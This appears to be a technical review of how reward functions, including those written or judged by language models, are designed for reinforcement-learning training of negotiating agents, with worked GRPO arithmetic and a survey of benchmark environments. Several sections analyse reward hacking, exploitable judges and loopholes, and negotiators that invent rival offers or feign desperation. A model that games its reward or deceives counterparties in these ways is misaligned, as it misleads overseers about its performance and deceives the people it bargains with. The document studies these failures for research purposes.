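# Using Language Models to Write Reward Functions for Multi-Turn Negotiation

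## Negotiation as a training task, and what its reward must express

Negotiation is a conversation in which parties with partly opposed interests look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. Large language models can negotiate in ordinary prose. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, gives procurement as an example of a business use, where software can negotiate with suppliers whom a firm could not afford to approach one at a time. The paper's standard for such an agent is whether it advances the economic interests of the firm it acts for, not whether it bargains like a human.

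Reinforcement learning is one way to make a model better at negotiating. The model negotiates many times, each attempt gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rewarded behavior becomes more likely. Researchers can write the reward as a formula, or they can have a language model produce it as a score, program code or written criteria, in which case it is called a generated reward. Either way, the reward is a proxy for what the designer wanted, and the model's words affect the result only through a whole conversation with an opponent.

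### One sale, with $20 to divide

A buyer wants a desk lamp and can spend at most $50. The lamp cost the seller $30. Neither knows the other's figure. Each figure is a reservation value, the worst deal that a party should accept, and it depends on what the party gets without a deal. Above $50 the buyer is better off keeping the money, and below $30 the seller is better off keeping the lamp. Any price in between leaves both better off. The $20 difference between the reservation values is the surplus, the gain that a deal creates, and the price determines how the two parties split it. At $36 the buyer gains $14 and the seller gains $6. At $50 the sale still goes through, but the buyer gains nothing.

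In this example, the buyer is the model being trained. In reinforcement learning, this model is called the policy because it chooses what to say and offer. A second language model, the partner model, plays the seller. The buyer opens at $25 and the seller asks for $48. The buyer offers $33, pointing to a scratch on the base, and the seller comes down to $38. The buyer proposes $36 with collection today, and the seller accepts. Each of these six messages, with any offer it contains, is a turn. The full sequence of turns, ending in an agreement, a walk-away or the turn limit, is a trajectory.

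If the client cares only about money, the true utility of this trajectory is $14. True utility is the outcome's value under the designer's intended objective. Some training environments provide it exactly, because their builders chose both private figures.

### The sale as a decision process

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, model this kind of sale as a Markov decision process with four parts, the standard mathematical description of sequential choices.

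The state consists of the dialogue so far, the buyer's budget, the list price and the product description, which the next choice can depend on. The seller's cost also affects what happens next, but it is hidden from the policy. For that reason, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit, describes multi-turn training as a partially observed process.

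The action is a complete message with its offer. In Liu and colleagues' format, a message has a private scratchpad, then the spoken text, then a formal move: offer to buy, offer to sell, accept, reject or quit. The environment deletes the scratchpad before the seller sees the message. In their sample turn, a buyer with a $50 budget faces an offer of $40. The buyer plans in the scratchpad to extract more surplus, tells the seller that it can only pay $35, and enters $35 as its move. A short program can then read the price from the move without interpreting the prose.

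In a negotiation, the transition to the next state is the partner's reply. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that when a model answers a single question, the next state is the old text with one more token (a word or piece of a word) appended, so the only randomness is in the model's own choices. A negotiation adds a second source of randomness, because the partner may answer the same $33 offer with a $38 counteroffer in one run and walk out in the next. The designer's choice of partner model therefore partly determines what the policy learns. Liu and colleagues have the environment intercept any seller's reply that goes below cost, so that the buyer cannot profit from concessions no rational seller would make.

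The fourth part is the reward. A terminal reward is a single number given at the end of the negotiation, for example 0.7 if the buyer keeps $14 of the $20. A per-turn reward is a number given for each of the policy's turns. Yang and colleagues describe a tradeoff between the two. Sparse rewards, which come only at the end, are easy to specify and hard to exploit, but they give a weak learning signal. Dense rewards guide the model step by step, but each added component gives the model another way to exploit the reward.

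According to the same survey, language model training almost always counts a late reward in full, so a deal at $36 earns the same reward after two offers as after six. If delay hurts the client, the designer has to account for that in the reward. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* names delay as one way an agent destroys value.

### How GRPO uses the reward

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to train models on mathematics problems. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do from a given starting point. GRPO instead samples several attempts from that point and uses their average reward as the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, stresses that how an attempt is rated depends entirely on the other attempts at the same prompt. In Liu and colleagues' work, the starting point is one product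 with its two private limits, and the group is eight negotiations over that product.

Four negotiations are enough to show the arithmetic. In each one, the policy negotiates for the lamp and receives the buyer's share of the surplus as its terminal reward.

| Ending | Reward | Reward minus group mean (0.4) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $34 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.37 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.34 |
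| Deal at $44 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.34 |
| No deal | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.37 |

The last column gives the advantage, which is the difference divided by the group's standard deviation (about 0.29). The update makes every token the policy wrote in the first two negotiations more likely and every token it wrote in the last two less likely, within limits on how far one update may move the model. The $44 deal earned the buyer $6, but the update still makes the tokens that produced it less likely because the other deals were better.

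Only differences in reward within the group affect what the policy learns, so a scorer that is too generous by the same amount everywhere does no harm. But a scorer that favours negotiations with a warm goodbye changes which of the four the policy learns from. A coarse reward also loses information. If a deal earns 1 and no deal earns 0, the three deals all get an advantage of +0.58, and the policy can't learn from the gap between $34 and $44. If all four negotiations end in deals, their rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from them.

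The method also doesn't distinguish good turns from bad ones within a trajectory. Suppose that in the $34 deal the buyer revealed its budget in the second message and the seller ignored it. That mistake still gets +1.37, the same as the buyer's other messages. Working out how much each turn contributed to the final result is called credit assignment, and GRPO with a terminal reward does very little of it. Zhang considers this crude but workable for short trajectories and increasingly uninformative over the 10 to 100 or more turns of longer agent tasks. Liu and colleagues limit the buyer to six messages, so the problem is relatively mild in their setup.

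*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for step-by-step rewards. It normalises the rewards of all steps in the group together, then gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onward. If the buyer's three turns have normalised rewards of +0.5, −1.0 and +1.2, each token in the opening turn receives 0.7, each token in the middle turn 0.2 and each token in the closing turn 1.2. A poor middle turn lowers the credit given to the opening that led to it.

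### Why the number is hard to get right

An opening offer of $25 may pull the negotiation towards a low price if the seller counters, but if the seller walks out, the buyer loses its share of $20. The value of the offer depends as much on the policy's own later turns as on the partner, since a low opening is a good move only if the buyer can recover from a refusal. Because the policy's later turns change during training, a fixed table of good and bad moves would go out of date.

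Even after a negotiation ends, the transcript may not show whether a move helped. Zhang proves this with a small construction that also applies to the lamp example. In the log, the buyer was firm whenever the seller had no other customer and soft whenever the seller had one. The text never mentions the other customer, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The log would be the same whether softness would have lost the sales that firmness won or firmness would have lost the sales that softness won, so no method that uses only the text, the move and the result can determine whether firmness helps or hurts. Under conditions that Zhang spells out, it does work to restore the situation exactly, hidden facts included, and try a different message, which is possible in a simulated negotiation but not with old transcripts.

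Some sales should not happen. If the seller's cost rises to $60 while the buyer's budget stays at $50, the lowest price the seller can accept loses the buyer $10, so the right result is no deal. A reward that counts agreements or punishes every failure to agree would push the policy to overpay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* lists accepting a deal that is worse than none, along with delay, among the ways to destroy value. The surplus formulas that researchers write usually handle this by scoring a walk-away at zero and a loss-making deal below zero. The policy still has to work out whether a worthwhile deal is possible, since it never sees the seller's cost.

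All of this assumes a client who cares only about the price, but many clients care about other things too. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two people who send an agent into a salary negotiation. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn. A new hire who hopes for a good relationship with the company may want it to be versatile, and it is far from clear how to write "versatile" as a formula. Honesty raises the same difficulty. A buyer that gets the lamp for $34 by inventing a rival offer earns the same 0.8 as one that gets that price truthfully, because the price doesn't reflect the lie or how the seller felt about the conversation. The best argument for using a language model in the reward is that it can process the words as well as the price.

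### What a language model can do in producing a reward

The simplest way to use a language model here is as a judge, prompted to score a conversation or a turn. Kwon and colleagues give the judge a description of the task, the client's wishes in words or examples, a text version of the episode and a question, then convert its answer into a 0 or a 1. A reward model, by contrast, is a network that engineers train to predict a score and then use as the reward. The accuracy of a judge's scores depends heavily on what information it receives. For the buyer, a price of $36 is close to the best possible if the lamp cost the seller $35 and mediocre if it cost $10, and a judge given only the dialogue can't distinguish the two cases.

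A language model can instead write the reward before training starts. It may write a function that computes a number from the price, the budget and the number of turns, or a list of criteria, such as "does not invent rival offers", for a judge to apply later. Code gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, but it can use only the quantities that the environment records. Mistakes are also systematic, because the same flawed line is used to score every negotiation. In some designs, the model revises the reward during training.

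When the model assigns credit, the result is already known. It reads the buyer's three turns and decides how much of the final 0.7 to credit to mentioning the scratch on the base and how much to offering to collect today. Its explanation of why a turn mattered can be fluent but wrong. Zhang notes that a critic that evaluates intermediate states in natural language has no direct counterpart in classical reinforcement learning. He also classes judges and critics as proxies until someone checks them against how the conversation actually continues.

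The language model's remaining job is to simulate the rest of the negotiation. It continues the dialogue several times from the end of one of the buyer's turns, and the outcomes determine that turn's score. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) rewards a reply in proportion to the number of simulated continuations that end in a successful deal. The model's errors affect the score through how it plays the other party, since it doesn't judge the reply itself. For example, if the simulated seller gives in to any mention of a scratch, mentioning scratches will score well.

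### Reward hacking

Each of these jobs can produce a reward that the policy learns to increase without serving the objective the reward stands for. This is called reward hacking, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of it. A stand-in reward is hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the opposite way. In the paper's example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth. If the stand-in reward covers only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks cleaning the two rooms higher. If it covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the sets of rooms the robot could clean, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. But the paper also proves that when every possible policy is considered,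 including those that act partly at random, a reversal always exists unless one of the two rewards is constant.

By that standard nearly every reward is hackable, so the definition is more useful as a warning than as a test. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower one, in which hacking occurs when the trained policy has a lower true reward than the base policy, a reference policy such as the model before training. Suppose an untrained buyer closes seven out of ten lamp deals at $40, for an average gain of $7 per negotiation. After training on the number of deals, it closes all ten at $50. The reward rises from 0.7 to 1.0 while the true utility falls from $7 to zero, which is hacking under both definitions. If it had instead closed all ten at $42, the average gain would be $8, which is not hacking under the narrower definition, even though a buyer that closed nine at $36 would have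 gained an average of $12.60.

The comparison with a base policy also explains why checking a reward before training gives limited assurance. In *Correlated Proxies*, the proxy and the true reward may differ without limit in situations that the base policy never or almost never reaches. A generated reward can therefore agree with true utility on every transcript from the untrained buyer but fail on transcripts that only a trained buyer produces. Detecting this failure requires measuring true utility throughout training. The environment can provide that measurement for the price of a lamp, but usually not for honesty or tone, which people have to judge by reading the transcripts.

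## The negotiation environments and how each one scores a result

Researchers need an environment that specifies true utility in order to compare a generated reward with it. An environment consists of the negotiation's rules, each side's private information, the partner, and the formula that scores the outcome. Researchers reuse the same few environments, and in some of them the formula omits things a client would care about.

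### Haggling over one price

The closest match to the lamp sale is AmazonHistoryPrice. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to test buyers and sellers when only the buyer sees the budget and only the seller sees the cost. It has 930 products with real descriptions and price histories. Liu and colleagues train on 802 of them and test on the other 128. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a split of the same size for a market with several buyers.

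In Liu and colleagues' version a negotiation lasts at most six rounds, with one message from each side per round. If the buyer has budget B, the seller has cost C and they agree on price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

and Liu and colleagues clip the result to between −1 and 1. One test product is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. A buyer that gets it for $30 earns 26 / 32.76, or 0.79. No deal earns 0. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1, and so does a badly formatted message.

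The formula also covers products whose cost exceeds the buyer's budget, where the buyer should walk away. Liu and colleagues describe the penalty for buying anyway as graded between −1 and 0, but under their rules it is always −1. The seller never accepts less than its cost, so the buyer overspends by at least the gap between budget and cost. The ratio is therefore −1 or lower before clipping, and clipping sets it to −1 however much the buyer overspends.

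Other work on the dataset uses different metrics. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) reports the deal rate, the sum of normalised profits, and the buyer's share of the surplus. These are more informative together, because a buyer that refuses every mediocre deal can raise its share of the surplus while its deal rate falls.

The private limits are also partly invented. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) sets the buyer's reference price and the seller's reservation value from each product's historical minimum, maximum and average prices. One artificial Christmas tree has a list price of $469.99 and once sold for $174.99. The lower price is a reasonable guess at what a seller might accept, but it doesn't record what the tree cost. Utility in this environment is therefore exact only relative to the limits researchers assigned.

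*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, a dataset of 6,682 human conversations about real advertisements for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics. Both sides see the listing price, and the buyer also has a private target price. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) uses the advertised items to train a seller. The seller's reward is the sale price divided by the listing price, or 0 without a deal, so a $32 sale on a $40 listing earns 0.8.

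Their seller has no cost, so any sale beats no sale. If the lamp seller from the earlier example listed the lamp at $48 and sold it for $10, this formula would give a reward of 0.21 even though the seller lost $20.

### Dividing a pile of items

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had pairs of crowdworkers divide a pile of five to seven books, hats and balls. Both people saw the same pile, but each had private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole pile. Some items had value to both, so they couldn't both score 10. After ten turns they could give up, and each would score 0. Otherwise, each person separately entered the division they thought they had agreed on, and both scored 0 if their entries conflicted. The dataset has 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios. On average, a dialogue has 6.6 turns and a turn has under eight words.

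A player's score is the total value of the items it receives. Jiang and colleagues divide this by 5, half the maximum. In an example from their prompts, the pile has four books worth 1 point each to the policy, a hat worth 4 and a ball worth 2. If the policy gets the hat and the ball, it has 6 points and a reward of 1.2. They also changed how a deal closes, so that one side writes out a complete division in a fixed format and the other explicitly accepts it. The environment restates the model's own values before every message because untrained models drifted away from them in long dialogues. Without this, a low score could come from either bad bargaining or using the wrong values.

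In CaSiNo, a dataset of 1,030 dialogues, two campers divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each camper has a private ranking of the supplies and gets 5 points for each package of the most important one, 4 for the next and 3 for the last. The dataset includes the reasons participants wrote for their priorities, such as getting dehydrated easily. All nine packages are worth 36 points to either camper, and Jiang and colleagues divide the score by 18.

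Trading is worthwhile because the campers have different priorities. Suppose Ana ranks food first and firewood last, Ben ranks firewood first and food last, and both rank water second. If they could split every supply evenly, each would get 1.5 packages of everything, worth 1.5 × (5 + 4 + 3) = 18 points. If Ana instead takes all the food and two packages of water, and Ben takes all the firewood and the remaining water, Ana gets 15 + 8 = 23 points and Ben gets 15 + 4 = 19. Both score more than they would with an even split, and the total rises from 36 to 42. No division has a higher total, because each package of food and firewood goes to the camper who values it more, and water is worth the same to both.

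*Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) calls an issue distributive if one side's gain is the other's loss, and compatible if both sides want the same thing. It calls a game integrative if the sides give the issues different weights, which lets Ana and Ben both gain.

The lamp sale is purely distributive, so it can't test whether a generated reward scores a good trade correctly, but CaSiNo can. A judge that favours equal splits might score the 18–18 split above the 23–19 one. The points would show that this is a mistake, because both campers get more from the 23–19 trade.

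However, the formula rewards the policy only for its own points. If the policy plays Ana's side, it scores even higher by taking all the food and all the water, which gives it 27 points and leaves Ben with 15. A designer who cares about the partner's result has to measure it separately. Lewis and colleagues do this by counting how many agreed deals are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other division would give one side more without giving the other less. Among their human pairs, 76.9% of agreed deals were Pareto optimal.

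### Contracts with five to ten terms

In the job interview, which Jiang and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a salary (20 to 51 thousand), the number of days off per week (2 to 7), a city, a company and a position. That makes 12,288 possible contracts. The recruiter wants a lower salary and fewer days off, and the candidate wants the opposite. The program draws each side's preferences for the other three issues at random, so the two sides may agree or clash on them. The value of a position depends on the company, so it can't be scored separately.

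The policy plays the recruiter. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores between 0 and 1, with private weights that add up to 1. The salary score is (51 − salary) / 31, with salary in thousands, so a salary of 30 thousand scores 0.68. If the negotiation ends without a deal, the reward is 0. A program generates the preferences, so it can produce unlimited scenarios.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) use larger contracts, with 7 to 10 issues. They train a seller in eight commercial domains and keep a ninth, used-car sales, for testing. Three to five issues in each contract are distributive. On the others, each party has its own preferred level, which may or may not match the other party's. Each party's private weights tend to concentrate on a few issues, which leaves plenty of room for trades. The seller opens, and the parties have up to 12 rounds.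 Every turn contains two or three sentences of prose and one structured action, which either accepts the deal or changes the terms in a ledger that both parties can read.

The seller's reward has three parts:

r = outcome − 0.05 × (share of its turns with format errors) − 0.05 × max(0, n − 9) / 3

The outcome is the seller's utility, scaled from 0 for its worst feasible contract to 1 for its best, or −0.3 if there is no deal. The number of rounds is n. A contract worth 0.60 after 11 rounds, with no format errors, scores 0.60 − 0.033 = 0.567.

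Because −0.3 is below the worst possible contract, this seller should accept any contract rather than let the negotiation fail. The environment can test how well a policy trades but not whether it can refuse a bad deal, which AmazonHistoryPrice does test. Tabacof and Joglekar also point out a loophole. A term that nobody mentions adds 0 to the raw utility, which can be better than the term's worst level, so leaving out an awkward term can raise the score. In most real contracts, leaving a term out would not settle it so favorably.

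### Six games in one setup

Jiang and colleagues combine CraigslistBargain, Deal or No Deal, CaSiNo and the job interview with two other games, the Ultimatum Game and Alliance. Their Ultimatum Game is based on the version for language models in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi et al., 2024). The policy and its partner divide a pool of money whose size both know, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The policy's reward is its share divided by half the pool. In Alliance, two stakeholders settle five issues in a construction project. Each stakeholder has private scores for the options and a minimum acceptable total. The policy's reward is its total points divided by 50, or 0 if that total is below its minimum. For example, if the minimum is 40, a 65-point deal gives a reward of 1.3.

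Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct plays both sides at first, and training changes only the policy. A conversation has at most ten turns. The reward comes at the end, and the training objective multiplies it by 0.9 for every step the deal took after the first. A deal with a reward of 1.0 at the third step counts for 0.81, while one with a reward of 1.2 at the sixth counts for 0.71. The original item-division games did not penalize delay. With the discount, a higher return may mean better deals or just faster ones. Jiang and colleagues also report the undiscounted reward, which separates the two.

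The games share a reward scale, but a reward of 1.0 means different things in different games. It means the full listing price in CraigslistBargain and an equal split in the Ultimatum Game. In CaSiNo it means half the available points, which both sides can exceed by trading. In the job interview it means the recruiter's ideal contract, the maximum possible. Rewards are useful for ranking training methods within one game, but an average over all six would have no clear meaning.

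Two of the games are also easier than their descriptions suggest. In Alliance, the first option on every issue has the highest score for both stakeholders, although both read in the prompt that the other's preferences are probably opposed. A policy that always proposed the first option on every issue would offer both sides their best deal without learning anything about the partner. The trained policy apparently didn't learn this shortcut, since its average discounted return on test scenarios was only 0.65 out of a possible 2. The Ultimatum Game has 15 combinations of pool size and round limit, and the program cycles through them to produce more scenarios, so the 100 held-out scenarios seem to repeat the ones used in training.

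### SOTOPIA's seven scores

SOTOPIA drops the formula altogether. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA*, built it to test social skill in general, and negotiation is one of several kinds of situation in it, along with persuasion and cooperation. It has 90 scenarios and 40 invented characters. Each character has a personality, a secret and a private goal for the scene, and how much of the partner's profile it can see depends on their relationship. Strangers see very little. The characters talk for up to 20 turns, and then a judge, originally GPT-4, reads the conversation and rates each character on seven dimensions:

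- Goal completion (0 to 10): how far the character achieved its private goal.
- Believability (0 to 10): whether it behaved naturally and in keeping with its profile.
- Knowledge (0 to 10): whether it learned something new and important.
- Secret (−10 to 0): whether it gave away what it wanted to hide.
- Relationship (−5 to 5): whether the conversation helped or damaged its relations with the other person.
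- Social rules (−10 to 0): whether it broke laws or social norms.
- Financial and material benefits (−5 to 5): what it gained or lost.

The overall score is the plain average of the seven ratings. It therefore counts conduct that a price formula misses, but it also lets better results make up for worse conduct, point for point. Suppose a judge reads two lamp sales. In one, the buyer pays $34 after inventing a rival offer, and the judge gives, in the order above, 9, 9, 4, 0, −1, −2 and 3. In the other, an honest buyer pays $38 and gets 6, 9, 4, 0, 1, 0 and 2. Both sets total 22, for an average of 3.14, so in this invented example the lie gains as many points as it loses. A designer who considers lying unacceptable would need different weights, or a rule outside the average.

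### Checking a reward where utility is stated, and where it isn't

The last column of the table shows whether each environment computes the score or relies on a judge's opinion. The limits and formulas for the six games in Jiang and colleagues' setup are their own.

| Environment | Private information | Limit | Size | Policy's final score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonHistoryPrice | Budget, cost | 6 rounds | 930 products | (Budget − price) / \|budget − cost\| | Stated |
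| CraigslistBargain | Buyer's target | 10 turns | 6,682 dialogues | Price / listing price | Partly stated (no seller's cost) |
| Deal or No Deal | Item values | 10 turns | 5,808 dialogues | Points / 5 | Stated |
| CaSiNo | Priorities | 10 turns | 1,030 dialogues | Points / 18 | Stated |
| Job interview | Weights, option values | 10 turns | Unlimited | Weighted sum, 0 to 1 | Stated |
| Ultimatum Game | None | 4, 6 or 8 rounds | 15 combinations | Share / half the pool | Stated |
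| Alliance | Option scores, minimum | 10 turns | Unlimited | Points / 50, or 0 below minimum | Stated |
| 2026 contracts | Weights, preferred levels | 12 rounds | 9 domains | Scaled utility minus penalties; −0.3 without a deal | Stated |
| SOTOPIA | Goals, secrets, parts of profiles | 20 turns | 90 scenarios | Seven ratings | Judged |

A generated reward is easy to check when the environment provides a utility formula. Researchers can run the policy several times on one scenario, have the language model score the transcripts, and apply the formula to the same transcripts. GRPO compares attempts at the same scenario, so a judge fails the check if it ranks Ana's 18-point deal above her 23-point deal.

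A stated utility function scores only the preferences someone wrote down. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) argues that measures based only on profit miss how much a buyer wants a particular item, and it proposes a metric that counts both. Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar met a related problem in *GameTalk* (2026), where they train models on conversational games with exact payoffs. One version of their policy, which earned extra reward for influencing its opponent, won more often, but the researchers had to read the conversations to find out how. Its messages were terse and unnatural. The payoffs didn't measure this, so the researchers added a judge to reward natural dialogue.

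In SOTOPIA, a judge's ratings can only be checked against ratings from people or a different model. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings followed human ratings most closely on goal completion, finances and relationships, so agreement on one dimension doesn't imply agreement on all seven. If the same judge supplies both the training reward and the final test score, the score can't show whether a policy has improved or has only learned to produce what the judge rates highly. A second judge helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's, and two models from the same family may well share some.

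### What one partner and a fixed dataset can't test

Even an exact score depends on the negotiating partner. Bianchi et al. found that models could raise their payoffs by 20% against standard GPT-4 by pretending to be desperate. That gain depends partly on how GPT-4 responds to desperation, and another partner might treat the same plea as a sign of weakness.

Davidson and colleagues designed their evaluation around this problem. Each model negotiates first with a copy of itself (self-play), then with each of the other models that passed a qualifying test (cross-play). The models receive private payoff tables and have ten rounds, and failure to agree on any issue gives both sides zero. Every model plays both roles and both starting positions, and the researchers average the results because the wording of a role or the advantage of speaking first could otherwise be mistaken for skill.

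Self-play shows how often a model reaches agreement and how much joint value it finds. It can't show which model bargains better, because one model's gains and losses cancel out when it plays both sides. A model that concedes easily may do fine against itself and then lose badly to a tougher partner, and a model that does poorly against its own copy may still beat others. In cross-play, even the strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

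For a trained policy, the same idea means testing against partners it never met in training. Liu and colleagues' buyer earned 0.77 against its training seller but 0.41 against GPT-5.4. That drop overstates the overfitting, because an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer also fell from 0.40 to 0.18 against the same sellers, which suggests that the new seller was harder to bargain with. Tabacof and Joglekar test every seller against two unfamiliar buyers from different companies. One of their small sellers improved mainly against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners, which the combined score didn't show. They note that with just one buyer per family, they can't separate a family effect from the behavior of a single model.

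The gap between models and people may be wider. In Lewis and colleagues' work, a trained agent outscored its simulated partner 7.1 to 4.2 but trailed human partners 4.3 to 5.0. These were small networks from 2017, so the size of the gap is little evidence about current models, but almost none of the newer environments here include a test with human partners. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compares people with four language models by the timing and rigidity of their concessions, which is one way to measure how closely a simulated partner resembles a person.

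A fixed set of human dialogues can't show how people would respond to something new. CraigslistBargain contains buyers' replies to what sellers actually wrote. If a trained seller makes an argument that none of those sellers used, the dataset has no reply to it and so no evidence about whether it works. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by taking only the items, prices and priorities from the old datasets and generating new conversations. But this replaces the human partner with a language model, so their results depend on how that one model bargains.

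## Rewards written by researchers as formulas, with no model in the loop

When an environment defines each side's utility with a formula, researchers can use that formula as the training reward. It takes almost no compute and gives the policy no judge model to exploit, so a reward function written by a language model is worth using only if it works better. But researchers still have to make decisions when they write a formula, and one of the most important in negotiation is what reward to give when the parties fail to agree.

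### A buyer rewarded with its share of the surplus

Liu and colleagues reward their buyer with its share of the surplus, (budget − price) / |budget − cost|. The table extends the earlier cologne example, where the buyer has a $56 budget, to other endings and to an invented case in which the cologne costs the seller $60.

| Seller's cost | Ending | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| $23.24 | Deal at $30 | 26 / 32.76 = 0.79 |
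| $23.24 | Deal at $56 | 0 |
| $23.24 | No deal | 0 |
| $60 | No deal | 0 |
| $60 | Buyer bids $60 | −1 |

A reward of zero can mean that the buyer spent its whole budget, missed a good deal or correctly refused an impossible one. GRPO can handle this ambiguity because it compares negotiations over the same product. For the $23.24 cologne, some negotiations in the group will usually end in deals with positive rewards, so walking away scores below the group's average. For the $60 cologne, no outcome can score above zero, so walking away is the best possible result.

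The training results fit this. The average reward rose from 0.02 to 0.83 on products with room for a deal, and from −0.44 towards zero on products without it. Every failure on the latter products receives a reward of −1, so the untrained buyer must have overbid or broken the format in about 44% of those negotiations.

The buyer and seller both start as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, and training changes only the buyer. Each training step covers 64 products with eight negotiations each, so 60 steps come to 30,720 negotiations. Training uses no example negotiations for the buyer to imitate and no penalty for diverging from the original model.

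Liu and colleagues divide the training run into four phases. The untrained buyer opened close to its budget, and in the first 12 iterations it learned to open far lower. Between iterations 12 and 20 it bid too low. Sellers kept refusing, negotiations dragged on, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point in the run. The reward stopped rising because the zero rewards from failed negotiations offset the high rewards from a few excellent deals. From iteration 20 to 30 the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. After that its opening offers fell again, but the deal rate stayed near 90%.

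The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain how the buyer got out of the deadlock. Suppose all eight buyers in a group open with the same $10 offer and only one gets a deal. The eight advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the shared opening cancel out. The update does favour what the successful buyer wrote afterwards, such as a well-timed concession.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to persuasion, but their sample transcript only weakly supports that. The trained buyer offers $10 for the cologne, which is listed at $70, and the seller immediately replies that it can't go below $30. Two offers later they settle at $30. The low opening offer seems to explain most of the discount, though the seller also helped by revealing its minimum too early. When the untrained buyer opens at $50 for the same product, the seller asks for $60 and gets $56.

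On the 128 test products, the trained buyer beat much larger models that had no training for this task:

| Buyer | Reward | Deal rate | Share of surplus in closed deals | Bids over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3, 30B | 0.77 | 92% | 0.84 | 0.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3, 30B | 0.01 | 73% | 0.24 | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 92% | 0.44 | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, 1T | 0.34 | 91% | 0.37 | 0.2% |
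| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking, 671B | 0.32 | 92% | 0.33 | 0% |

The larger models closed just as many deals but at much higher prices. Against the unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer's reward dropped to 0.41 and its deal rate fell to 75%, while a GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91% of its negotiations. Since a quarter of the trained buyer's negotiations failed, its reward implies a share of about 0.54 in the deals that closed. Liu and colleagues report that share as 0.41 too, so at least one of their numbers must be wrong or be defined differently.

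They also prompted the training seller to beg, insult or refuse almost everything. The trained buyer earned 0.70 against the begging seller, 0.50 against the insulting one and 0.12 against the stubborn one, and led every other buyer in all three tests. The size of its lead is less certain, because the paper gives two different sets of GPT-5.4 results for the insulting and stubborn sellers.

### How the score for no deal changes what a policy learns

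Liu and colleagues score a failed negotiation at 0, and Tabacof and Joglekar score it at −0.3. The difference affects how much risk a policy should take. Suppose the lamp buyer can accept $44 on its last turn, for a reward of 0.3, or hold out for $36, for a reward of 0.7, and risk the negotiation failing. If failure scores 0, holding out is better when the chance of success is above 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. If failure scores −0.3, the chance must be above 0.6 / 1.0, or 60%.

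The no-deal score also changes which deals GRPO reinforces. The table uses the four lamp negotiations from the earlier GRPO example and changes only the score for the failed one.

| Ending | Buyer's share | Advantage if no deal = 0 | Advantage if no deal = −0.3 | Advantage if no deal = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal at $34 | 0.8 | +1.37 | +1.18 | +0.95 |
| Deal at $40 | 0.5 | +0.34 | +0.43 | +0.51 |
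| Deal at $44 | 0.3 | −0.34 | −0.06 | +0.22 |
| No deal | n/a | −1.37 | −1.55 | −1.67 |

A harsh penalty for failing to reach a deal teaches the policy to accept weak deals. With a score of 0 for no deal, training discourages the weak $44 deal. With a score of −0.3, training hardly affects that deal, and with −1, training encourages it.

The right score for no deal depends on what the client gets without one. For Liu and colleagues' buyer, zero is correct by construction, because paying the full budget and keeping the money are worth the same. Tabacof and Joglekar deliberately give their seller no alternative to a deal. That suits a firm that must sell, but a firm with another customer waiting would want the seller to refuse some contracts. If the other customer's contract is worth 0.4 on the same scale, the no-deal score should be 0.4.

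Neither paper varies the no-deal score alone, and the two train different roles in different environments. The arithmetic is therefore better evidence of the score's effect than a comparison of their deal rates.

### A bad deal that scores the same as none

A formula also has to separate a justified refusal from a loss-making deal. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained buyers and sellers with a reward that doesn't. It has four parts:

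R = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Parsing is the fraction of messages that contain a valid command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run. Consistency checks that the model doesn't accept or propose terms worse than ones already rejected. All four parts range from 0 to 1. The surplus share is 0 if there is no deal or the model accepts a loss.

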